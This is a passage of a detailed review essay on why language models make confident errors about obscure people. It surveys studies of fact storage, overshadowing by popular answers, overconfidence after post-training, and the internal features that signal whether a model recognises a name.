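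Models also fail on facts that appear many times. Academics list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them, so few publications should appear only once. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. In Zhong and colleagues' authorship test, the models likewise got very few names right, even for papers with dozens of citations.

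Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a language model can store in its parameters. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on these alone. They measured what the models had learned in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one when each appeared 100 times.

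At that rate, the largest models should have plenty of room. The invented birth dates have 67,200 possible values, which takes 16 bits, and all six facts take about 47 bits. Storing six such facts about each of 8 billion people would take roughly 375 billion bits, or fewer than 190 billion parameters at two bits each. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. This ignores the space needed for names and for everything else a model learns, but it suggests that models lack exposures to these facts more than they lack space, since no corpus states Osslund's birthday 1,000 times.

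Uninformative text makes the shortage worse. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part biographies with seven parts "junk" text, the models' capacity for biographies seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity was slightly below what the models had achieved with 100 exposures and no junk. Other text in the training data therefore interferes most with learning rare facts. Putting a special marker in front of every biography, much as a domain name might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

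Kandpal and colleagues' largest model answered some questions correctly with only about ten relevant documents, so a hundred exposures is not a minimum. But Osslund's birthday is on only one page.

Differences in how often a model has seen each name may also explain why it misses a paper's tenth author more often than its first. Zhong and colleagues found that, among answers with at least one correct author, GPT-4o missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth about 70% of the time. Reference lists often shorten long author lists, so a citation can name the first author but not the tenth. However, a model may also be less likely to get a name right after it has already written several wrong ones.

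### When facts and fabrications appear during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models through training on similar biographies. To distinguish knowledge of a fact from memory of a sentence, they tested the models on each person with sentence patterns the models had not seen for that person. Learning went through three phases. The models first learned general frequencies, such as how common each university is. Their performance then stalled at the level expected from guessing with these frequencies and no knowledge of individuals. They began to connect facts with names only after this plateau.

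The length of the stall is almost proportional to the number of people in the data. During the stall, the model forms the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the point where it predicts a fact about that person. Attention is the part of the network that determines which earlier words feed into each prediction. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a model that had passed the stall, the new model didn't stall.

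An uneven mix of people also shortens the stall, because the model can form these patterns from the most frequent names. But the least frequent names then determine how quickly it learns about the whole population. Text about footballers like Castanhal may therefore help a model learn to recall facts about anyone, but leave it with few chances to learn any about Osslund.

Before the third phase, the model responded to an unfamiliar name by predicting values according to their general frequencies, which was the best it could do. When it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to predict specific wrong values for people outside the training data. It was too confident in these values, though less confident than it was about people it had seen. Learning to recall some people thus made the model worse at predicting facts about others. The singleton bound doesn't require this, because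 a model that spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates would satisfy it.

The effect may be weaker in real pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on the same population, whereas real text keeps introducing new people, and training penalises confident wrong predictions about them.

When the researchers continued training the model on new individuals, its accuracy on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the new training data only partly prevented this.

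### How common facts displace rare ones

If a model has not reliably learned Osslund's birthday, facts about better-known people can influence its answer. One version of this is knowledge overshadowing, which *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) defines as answering a prompt about a rare case with the answer that belongs to a similar but more common one. Suppose thousands of pages give a famous historian's birthday and one page gives Osslund's. The sentences share most of their words, such as "the historian" and "was born on". A model that relies too much on the shared words may give the famous historian's date for both.

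*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) predicts errors by deleting the distinguishing words from a prompt and checking how much the answer's probability changes. If "3 March" is about as probable without "Henrike Osslund" in the prompt, her name had little influence on the answer.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) fits a formula to the size of the effect:

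R = α × log(P/P₀)

R is the rate of fabrication, P is how many times more common the dominant fact is than the rare one, and α and P₀ are fitted constants. Every tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. This relationship can hold only over a limited range of P, because R can't exceed 100%.

The rate also grows with model size, which seems to contradict Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall more obscure references. Both could be true if larger models store more rare facts overall but also generalise more strongly from a common fact when it competes with a rare one.

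Ordinary wrong answers provide weaker evidence. Ni and colleagues found that 40% to 70% of them were more popular entities than the right answers, such as a better-known director for a film. But about half would be more popular even if wrong answers were no more popular than right ones on average. Questions that models get wrong also tend to have obscure answers, so even a random alternative would often be better known.

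*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) keeps each multiple-choice question and its right answer fixed, and varies how well known the wrong options are. The 22 models tested tended to choose famous wrong options over less famous right ones. One, for example, picked Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici. In the hardest version, the correlation between being right and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89, but much of that comes from the design, because the wrong options in that version are the popular ones.

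### Facts that a model holds but doesn't produce

GPT-4o could recognize the correct author lists for many papers whose authors it could not name, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that it mostly fails to retrieve the names rather than lacking the knowledge. The gap was widest for papers with 65 to 256 citations, where GPT-4o scored only 6% to 8% when it had to name the authors but 97% to 98%, after a correction for guessing, when it had to pick the right list.

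However, a model can pass this test without having stored anything about a paper. The wrong lists in the main version mix names at random, so a correct list of, for example, four Japanese names looks more like a research group. In the harder versions, recurring names can reveal the correct list. The results therefore set an upper limit on what the model has stored about rarely cited papers, and the true amount could be much lower.

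Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for missing answers inside the models. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the last step turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Applying that step to earlier layers gives a rough reading of which answers are already present there. They compared each right answer with up to eight other answers to the same type of question, and counted it as readable if its first token scored highest in the middle layers. About one in nine right answers would count as readable by chance.

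In the eight main models, 23% to 42% of the right answers that did not come first were readable. A probe trained to pick out right answers found 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Only 10% to 16% were readable by all three methods. Models therefore seem to hold a trace of the right answer in a substantial minority of failures.

The same experiment suggests that popularity alone does not explain why models give popular answers. In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average internal state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this general preference was related to how common the tokens were. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the state linked to token frequency, they corrected only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2% for random changes of the same size.

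The right answer usually had too little support of its own. When the researchers raised its support to the level typical of correct answers, its first token became the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38% of cases. The researchers had to know the right answer to do this, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned it.

Rewording questions gives more direct evidence of stored facts. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another. Unless the correct answer was a lucky guess, the model must have had some access to the fact, but these cases make up at most 9% of the 500 questions. The models were also fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters in the main set, and larger ones may hold more facts that they fail to produce.

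### What explains the errors about each person

The absence of any text about Dremmick is enough to explain a wrong date, because a model has no date to store or retrieve. Common facts can still affect which wrong date it produces. One of the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai was 1 January, which probably appears in text far more often than most dates.

Thousands of pages repeat Castanhal's birthday, so neither the singleton bound nor a lack of exposure predicts an error about it. An unusually worded question might still occasionally make the model fail to recall the date. But if only one page names Castanhal's primary school, that fact is as hard to learn as Osslund's birthday, even though Castanhal is famous.

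An ideal learner would remember the page that gives Osslund's birthday. Real models probably get the date wrong mainly because one exposure among trillions of tokens is too few for them to learn it, and they may then give a better-known historian's date instead. Retrieval failures probably matter more for facts that most of her dozen documents repeat, such as her university. A model might produce those facts if the user rewords the question, but rewording is unlikely to help with a date the model never stored. This ranking of causes is an inference, because the experiments used invented people, academic papers and Wikipedia subjects, not real people with about a dozen documents each.

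## Are models more confident than they should be about little-known people?

Language models are overconfident about little-known people. Their confidence, measured by token probability, falls as the subject of a question becomes more obscure, but their accuracy falls faster, so their overconfidence grows. Near-certain errors, however, may be most common for moderately well-known subjects. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and subjects with Wikipedia articles, and there is much less evidence on models' stated confidence and tone.

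### Token probability falls more slowly than accuracy

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, asked three models to name the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birth cities of basketball players. They measured confidence as the mean token probability of each answer, and popularity as the number of Wikipedia language editions covering the film, song or player.

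| Question | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film's director | Llama 3 8B | 73% | 91% | 18 points |
| | Qwen2 7B | 43% | 82% | 39 points |
| | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Song's performer | Llama 3 8B | 39% | 80% | 41 points |
| | Qwen2 7B | 26% | 78% | 52 points |
| | GPT-3.5 | 73% | 95% | 21 points |
| Player's birthplace | Llama 3 8B | 13% | 60% | 47 points |
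| | Qwen2 7B | 10% | 75% | 65 points |
| | GPT-3.5 | 35% | 79% | 44 points |

(The gaps come from the unrounded figures.)

The films are the best-known subjects and the basketball players the least known. All three models were least confident about the players, but also worst calibrated on them. GPT-3.5's confidence was 20 points lower for players than for films, but its accuracy was 60 points lower.

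These sets differ in more than popularity. Text about a film usually names the director, while text about a player often leaves out the birthplace, so the birthplace questions would be harder even for equally famous subjects. Comparing subjects within one set avoids most of this problem. Within each set, confidence still rose with popularity for every model. Accuracy rose too, except that Qwen2's accuracy on players hardly changed. GPT-3.5 was overconfident at every level of popularity, but its accuracy rose faster than its confidence, so it was less overconfident about better-known subjects. Ni and colleagues found similar trends for the other two models.

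They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the right answer. This count usually predicted accuracy and confidence better than the subject's popularity did, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding about training documents. For Llama 3's answers about songs, the count's correlation with accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the song's popularity.

The absolute size of these gaps is less trustworthy than the trend, because some of the measured overconfidence comes from averaging token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the first token of a city's name a probability of 0.4 and each of the two remaining tokens almost 1. The mean is about 0.8, although the model gave that city only a 40% chance. Ni and colleagues also dropped every question on which any of the three models gave an empty answer or named something that Wikidata doesn't list, so the figures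 leave out abstentions and names that a model made up entirely.

### Does a familiar name raise confidence by itself?

In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, a subject's popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that a familiar name can make a model more confident even when it doesn't know the answer. Accuracy could still rise faster than confidence as popularity increases, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how steeply.

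However, the comparison favours confidence. Each answer is scored only as right or wrong, and a score with two values can't closely match a ranking of thousands of films. GPT-3.5 was right about 95% of the films, so the rank correlation between its accuracy and popularity could have been at most about 0.39, whereas the correlation for confidence could have reached 1. If we divide each correlation by its maximum, confidence has the higher result in only four of the nine cases, and in one of those the two are almost equal. Familiarity may still inflate confidence, but this count is weak evidence for it.

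### Post-training multiplies near-certain errors

An average can hide the errors a model makes when it is almost sure, which matter most to someone relying on token probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these errors in five pairs of models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, where each pair was a pretrained model and the assistant its developers made from it. The 22,267 questions came from PopQA and from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions written by enthusiasts. An answer of n tokens counted as near-certain if the n-th root of its probability was at least 0.95, which for a four-token answer means a probability of at least 0.81.

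The pretrained models made between 38 and 104 near-certain errors each. The assistants made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many as their pretrained counterparts.

Those multiples exaggerate the loss of reliability, because the assistants also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many correct near-certain answers. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong is a better measure, and it rose from 3–4% in the pretrained models to 11–26% in the assistants.

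Huang and colleagues report inconsistent counts. In one place they give 97 near-certain errors for the pretrained Mistral 7B and 1,366 for its assistant version, and in another they give 63 and 1,630. Accuracy falls after post-training in one of their tables and rises in another. But every version of the counts shows a large increase in near-certain errors, so the direction of the change is more reliable than any single figure.

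Some of the increase comes from the prompt format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat formatting and gave three assistants a bare question to complete, the number of near-certain errors fell but was still 4 to 14 times as high as for the pretrained models. Most of the rest presumably comes from changes to the models' parameters.

They could also follow one model through post-training, because the developers of Tülu 3 published its intermediate versions. The number of near-certain errors grew at every stage:

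| Stage | Near-certain errors | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 4% |
| After training on example conversations | 258 | 8% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 852 | 13% |

### Why preference training could have this effect

In preference training, developers give the model pairs of answers with one marked as better, and adjust the model to favour the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity for each pair:

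loss = −ln σ(β × Δ)

- Δ is how much further training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer than towards the rejected one, measured in logarithms of probability.
- β is a fixed positive number.
- σ is the sigmoid, which always rises as its input rises.

Increasing Δ therefore reduces the loss, however large Δ already is. The formula is also the same whether a pair concerns a fact the model has learned or one it has never encountered. Huang and colleagues argue that, as a result, training keeps widening the margin between the leading answer and the alternatives, even where the model has no knowledge to justify that margin.

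The formula shows a pressure on the answers used in training, but it doesn't prove that false answers to other questions also become more probable. To test the explanation, Huang and colleagues capped the term inside the sigmoid, with a lower cap where the original model was less certain, and trained Mistral's assistant further with and without the cap. After one pass through the preference data, the capped model made 1,591 near-certain errors and the uncapped model made 1,630. After eight passes, the capped model made 1,559 and the uncapped model made 2,409. Unlimited margins thus seem to explain much of the damage from heavy repetition. Because the cap changed little after a single pass, the experiment does less to explain why ordinary assistants are so often sure of false answers.

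### How far the right answer is from the wrong one

Huang and colleagues found that when two assistants were nearly certain of a wrong answer, the right answer was often well below second place, especially in a dataset with many obscure subjects. They took 500 such errors from each assistant, ranked every token in the vocabulary by its score at the start of the answer, and looked up the first token of the right answer. On TriviaQA, where most subjects are well known, its median rank was 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the median was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen3. The right token ranked below 100th in 35% of Mistral's PopQA errors and 19% of Qwen3's, compared with 8% and 6% on TriviaQA.

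For obscure subjects, then, the correct answer was usually not a close contender. A rank of 42 out of tens of thousands isn't evidence of partial knowledge, since any common name or city would rank fairly high after a question that asks for one. Ruscio and Thompson found traces of right answers more often, but their test was far easier because it compared the right answer with a handful of alternatives instead of the whole vocabulary.

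Asking again usually doesn't expose these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question, with some randomness, the assistants repeated the same false name for about 68% of their near-certain errors. Telling them to admit uncertainty didn't help much. In one test, it removed 6% of near-certain errors but also about a third of the correct answers.

### Famous wrong answers

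Familiarity can also come from the answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that the average confidence of its 22 models stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether they chose an obscure option or a famous one, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure choices to 3% for famous ones. Accuracy fell largely because several versions of the questions were designed to make the famous options wrong. That design doesn't explain the flat confidence, which means the models' probabilities gave almost no warning that famous choices were more likely to be wrong.

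Models make some of these errors even on questions they can answer. Five of the models first answered without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, they then chose correctly only 52% of the time when all three wrong options were more famous than the right one. In another version, where the right choice was "None of the above", the models picked it 11% of the time, less often than chance, and picked the most famous name 34% of the time. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy improved with size, but the preference for famous options did not weaken. This preference was weaker in leading commercial models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy still fell from 65% with randomly chosen wrong options to 59% with famous ones.

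This evidence concerns how well known the answers are, not the people, and a little-known person can have a well-known birthplace. It suggests that a model that hasn't learned Henrike Osslund's birthplace may guess a large city, with at least as much confidence as in an ordinary guess. It doesn't show that the model would be more confident about Osslund than about Rui Castanhal.

### Stated confidence and willingness to answer

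Ni and colleagues also asked their models to judge whether they could answer each question correctly. On songs, Llama 3's judgments were right 40% of the time and Qwen2's 30%. The models answered 39% and 26% of the song questions correctly, so they would have scored about as well by always judging that they could answer. A cut-off on token probability did much better, correctly classifying 75% of Llama 3's answers and 83% of Qwen2's as right or wrong, although the researchers had tuned it on similar questions. These models are now old, and Ni and colleagues did not break the judgments down by popularity.

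Tests of newer models more often record whether a model answers at all. For the first version of a test called AA-Omniscience, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used a program to write 6,000 difficult questions from authoritative sources on law, health, software engineering and other professional subjects. One asks which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident. The test reports two main figures besides accuracy:

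- The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. The denominator includes abstentions and partly correct answers.

Current models differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer correctly. On the latest question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. These scores imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was right on 67% of the older set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and had a net score of 43. It therefore answered about 24% wrongly, almost three-quarters of what it didn't get right. The sets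 differ, so the two results don't measure progress precisely.

Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the latest set, at 4%. When they lack an answer, they almost always decline to give one. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, comes next at 8%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

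The hallucination rate is the more relevant figure for obscure people, because models can't correctly answer most questions about them. But AA-Omniscience doesn't separate out questions about people or sort its questions by obscurity. A model might be better or worse at detecting that it doesn't recognise a name than at detecting that it can't recall a court case.

Companies' headline hallucination rates have the same limitation, because a single overall rate can't show whether the errors fall on obscure people. These rates can also change. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, and about three hours later gave 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The same edit lowered the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected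 its best estimate of performance.

### Tests that ask about people

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, came closer to the questions that users ask. They drew random entities from Wikidata, including people, businesses and paintings, and asked 25 models for a short overview that covered three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. Software first checked whether the model had declined, and then whether its answer matched the Wikipedia description of the subject. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but they show how widely assistants differ:

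| Model | Declined | Answer didn't match the subject | Answer matched the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | under 1% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 7% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 30% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 22% | 22% |

A model that declines many questions can still answer the rest badly. The small open model gpt-oss-20b declined more than half the questions, and half of the answers it gave didn't match the subject. An answer that matches the subject can still be inaccurate in detail. Among the larger commercial models' answers that reached the next check, about 40% got exactly one of the three requested facts wrong or left it out.

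The software that judged whether answers matched agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Robertson and colleagues used page views and similar statistics to adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions, but they did not split the main results by popularity, so their figures can't show whether models decline to answer more often when people are more obscure.

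One test does isolate a little-known person, but it covers only him. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist with no known namesakes, asked some thirty models for "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the results himself. Thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors. Grok 4 made nine and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Some models gave him false awards and employers, and five each placed him in a different research group that he identified as fabricated.

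This avoids the main weakness of checking claims about obscure people against the web, since Monperrus knows which undocumented claims are true. But counting errors favours models that write little. Six of the thirteen error-free biographies contained phrases like "I don't have", and the longest biography was about eight times the length of the shortest. The test covered one person, with one biography per model, so the ranking could easily change for someone else. It still shows that recent models can fabricate details about an academic whose name and field they recognise.

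### Highest confidence, widest gap or a peak in the middle?

Measured by token probability, the models Ni and colleagues studied became less confident as subjects became less popular. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained were also less confident about people absent from their training data than about people in it. These results contradict the claim that fabrications are most confident for the least documented people, if confidence means token probability. The claim remains untested for tone, because none of these studies scored the hedging in answers about people at different levels of fame.

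The evidence for a widening gap is much stronger, at least among subjects with Wikipedia articles, but the gap may not keep widening for people as little known as Paul Dremmick. Once accuracy reaches zero, the gap equals the model's confidence and shrinks if confidence keeps falling. In Zhong and colleagues' authorship test, nearly all the names were already false for papers with dozens of citations. If accuracy on other personal facts also stops falling that early, the gap could be widest for people like Osslund and somewhat narrower for Dremmick.

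Huang and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether confident errors peak at some level of popularity. In PopQA, the assistants' rate of near-certain errors was highest for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, and lower for both more popular and less viewed subjects. But that range is very broad, it covers entities of every kind, and even the least-viewed subjects have a Wikipedia article, which Osslund doesn't.

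Such a peak can arise even if the model is not unusually confident about people in the middle. Suppose a model is near-certain of 80% of its answers about people like Castanhal, and 1% of those near-certain answers are wrong. For people like Osslund the figures are 20% and 50%, and for people like Dremmick they are 2% and 100%. Near-certain errors then make up 0.8% of all answers about people like Castanhal, 10% for people like Osslund and 2% for people like Dremmick. They are most common for people like Osslund, although the model is near-certain about them far less often than about people like Castanhal.

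A stronger finding would be a peak in confidence itself, with higher confidence in false answers about partly familiar people than in false answers about unfamiliar ones. Ni and colleagues' results weakly hint at this. Llama 3 got 87% of the players' birthplaces wrong, and its confidence matched the correctness of its answers very slightly less well for better-known players (a correlation of −0.05). This would be expected if a more familiar name raised the model's confidence in answers that were still wrong.

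Abstention could also produce a peak in the number of fabrications. In Giordano and Razniewski's tests, GPT-5.4 was far more likely to make statements about real people than about things that do not exist. An assistant might therefore decline to describe Dremmick but invent a career for Osslund, because it recognises her name just well enough to answer. No study in this group measures this directly, which would require recording confidence, errors and abstentions together for people ranging from the famous to the undocumented.

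## What happens inside a model when it reads a name it barely knows?

A model's internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names before it writes the first word of an answer. Some assistants then decline to answer about unfamiliar names, while others make unhedged claims about people who don't exist. The internal signal is a much better guide to how familiar a name is than to whether the model has learned the fact a user wants. This matters most for people like Henrike Osslund, whose name a model may half recognise.

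### Features and steering

As a model reads, it keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the list in every layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers in each list. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list. They call a pattern a feature if it appears when the text has a recognisable property, such as mentioning a city by name.

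A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that finds such patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites each of the model's lists as a sum of a few entries:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

- x is the model's list of numbers for one token in one layer.
- Each d is a pattern from the dictionary.
- Each a is the strength of that pattern in this list. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse.
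- b is a fixed offset.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which patterns to learn. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

A feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test for a causal effect, researchers steer the model, which means adding extra d to its list while it runs, and see whether its answer changes.

### Features for known and unknown names

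In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signs of recognition in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the pretrained models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the entities in between, so the study provides little evidence about half-known names.

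The researchers compared how often each feature was active at the end of known and unknown names, then picked the features that separated the two groups well for all four types of entity. One of these features was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Another was active on Michael Jordan, "12 Angry Men" and LeBron James.

Next, they steered the assistant version of the smaller Gemma 2 model as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost every question, while amplifying the known-entity feature made it decline slightly fewer than it did without steering. For example, the unsteered assistant declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they amplified the known-entity feature. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma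 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have linked the answer "I don't know" to a recognition signal that already existed.

The features also affect recall. The attention that carries facts from a name to the answer is stronger for known names. Amplifying the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention even when the name was known, so an unfamiliar name may make the model both more likely to decline and less able to use whatever it has stored about the person.

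The model was much worse at reporting that it didn't recognize an entity. When asked "Are you sure you know the player…?", it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering changed this only a little.

### Does the model rely on these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered strongly, adding a pattern with about twice the magnitude of the model's whole internal list of numbers at that point. Steering that strong could trigger processes that play no part in ordinary answers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same two features at strengths the features reach without steering.

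On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering still raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one to the other. If the feature fully explained why the model declines to answer more often when the entity is unknown, copying its value would reproduce the whole difference. Copying the unknown-entity feature reproduced 12% of the difference and copying the known-entity feature reproduced 5%, and neither effect was clearly distinguishable from zero.

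Another test used two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The model was right 11 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The model's state at the name therefore affects its accuracy, but this one feature accounts for little of that effect.

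Broader patterns of activity affect whether a model answers more than single features do, though not consistently. Che and Li calculated the average difference between Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for known and unknown names. Copying the strength of this pattern from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined. Removing the pattern from unknown names eliminated only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. Recognition seems to influence whether a model answers, but no single feature controls this.

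### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have traced in more detail how recognizing a name might lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces the work to general readers. Using the method described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the researchers replace parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute trained to approximate them, then map which features strengthen or weaken which others.

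One test name was Michael Batkin, which Haiku doesn't recognise. When it continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further, and these features also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

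When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Steering gave some support to this account. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

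This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a person but lacks the fact. Asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, Haiku declined. Asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. Karpathy's name had probably activated these features enough to turn off the default refusal, although the model had no correct title ready. It then gave a plausible title from his field.

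The researchers say they needed strengths that were quite high relative to the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, which counts against the account. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose examples where their method gave a clear picture, and a single invented citation can't show how often recognition leads to fabrication.

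In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) suggests that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default instead of declining. Kazei asked the model 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. It got about 100 of the obscure questions wrong and declined none of them. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions of that kind named a year. The model seems to have declined because of recent dates, not obscurity. Kazei also found no distinct feature for making things up.

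Kazei steered Qwen3 to begin every answer like a refusal, but the model actually refused only about a third of the time and otherwise went on to answer the question. Steering the other way turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The pattern therefore seems to control how an answer opens more than what the model can recall.

### Recognition without restraint in Bielik

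A model can have a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish assistants with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The prompts asked in Polish who a person was and requested a one-sentence answer, covering 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones with plausible Polish names.

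Brzezinka measured how concentrated the model's activity was at the end of the question, before the answer began. One of the two measures was:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each p is one unit's share of the total squared activity in a layer. In a layer of four units, the concentration is 1 if one unit accounts for all the activity and 0.25 if all four contribute equally.

In each model, the better of the two measures separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98. A classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best layer and measure after seeing the results inflates such scores, but when Brzezinka shuffled the labels, the same procedure rarely exceeded about 0.71.

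The measures separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well (0.97 to 1.00), so the odd spelling of invented names can't explain most of the result. Obscure and invented athletes were harder to tell apart (0.70 to 0.82), which means these models process an obscure athlete's name much more like an invented one than like a celebrity's.

The answers showed almost no sign of this. Brzezinka collected five answers per athlete from each model, 2,520 in all, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people. An AI classifier labeled two answers as refusals, one as a hedged non-answer, and the other 2,517 (99.88%) as direct assertions.

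Bielik made flat statements about invented athletes almost as consistently as about famous ones, so its tone was most misleading where it had the least information. However, the audit looked for answers that avoided the question, so it may have counted an assertion containing "probably" as direct.

The request for a single sentence may have discouraged the models from declining. But given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the obscure ones, so Bielik's post-training is probably why it almost never declined. Gemma's tendency to decline also had a drawback, since it declined all five times for 7 of the famous athletes, or one in six.

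The familiarity signal was far less useful for judging answers about famous athletes. Under strict marking, the largest Bielik model answered correctly all five times for only 19 of the 42 athletes, and the smallest for none. Many of the wrong answers added invented achievements to a correct description, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Neither measure of concentration reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. Ferrando and colleagues had more success with an uncertainty feature in an assistant version of Gemma, but its AUROC was only 0.73.

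### Familiarity as a matter of degree

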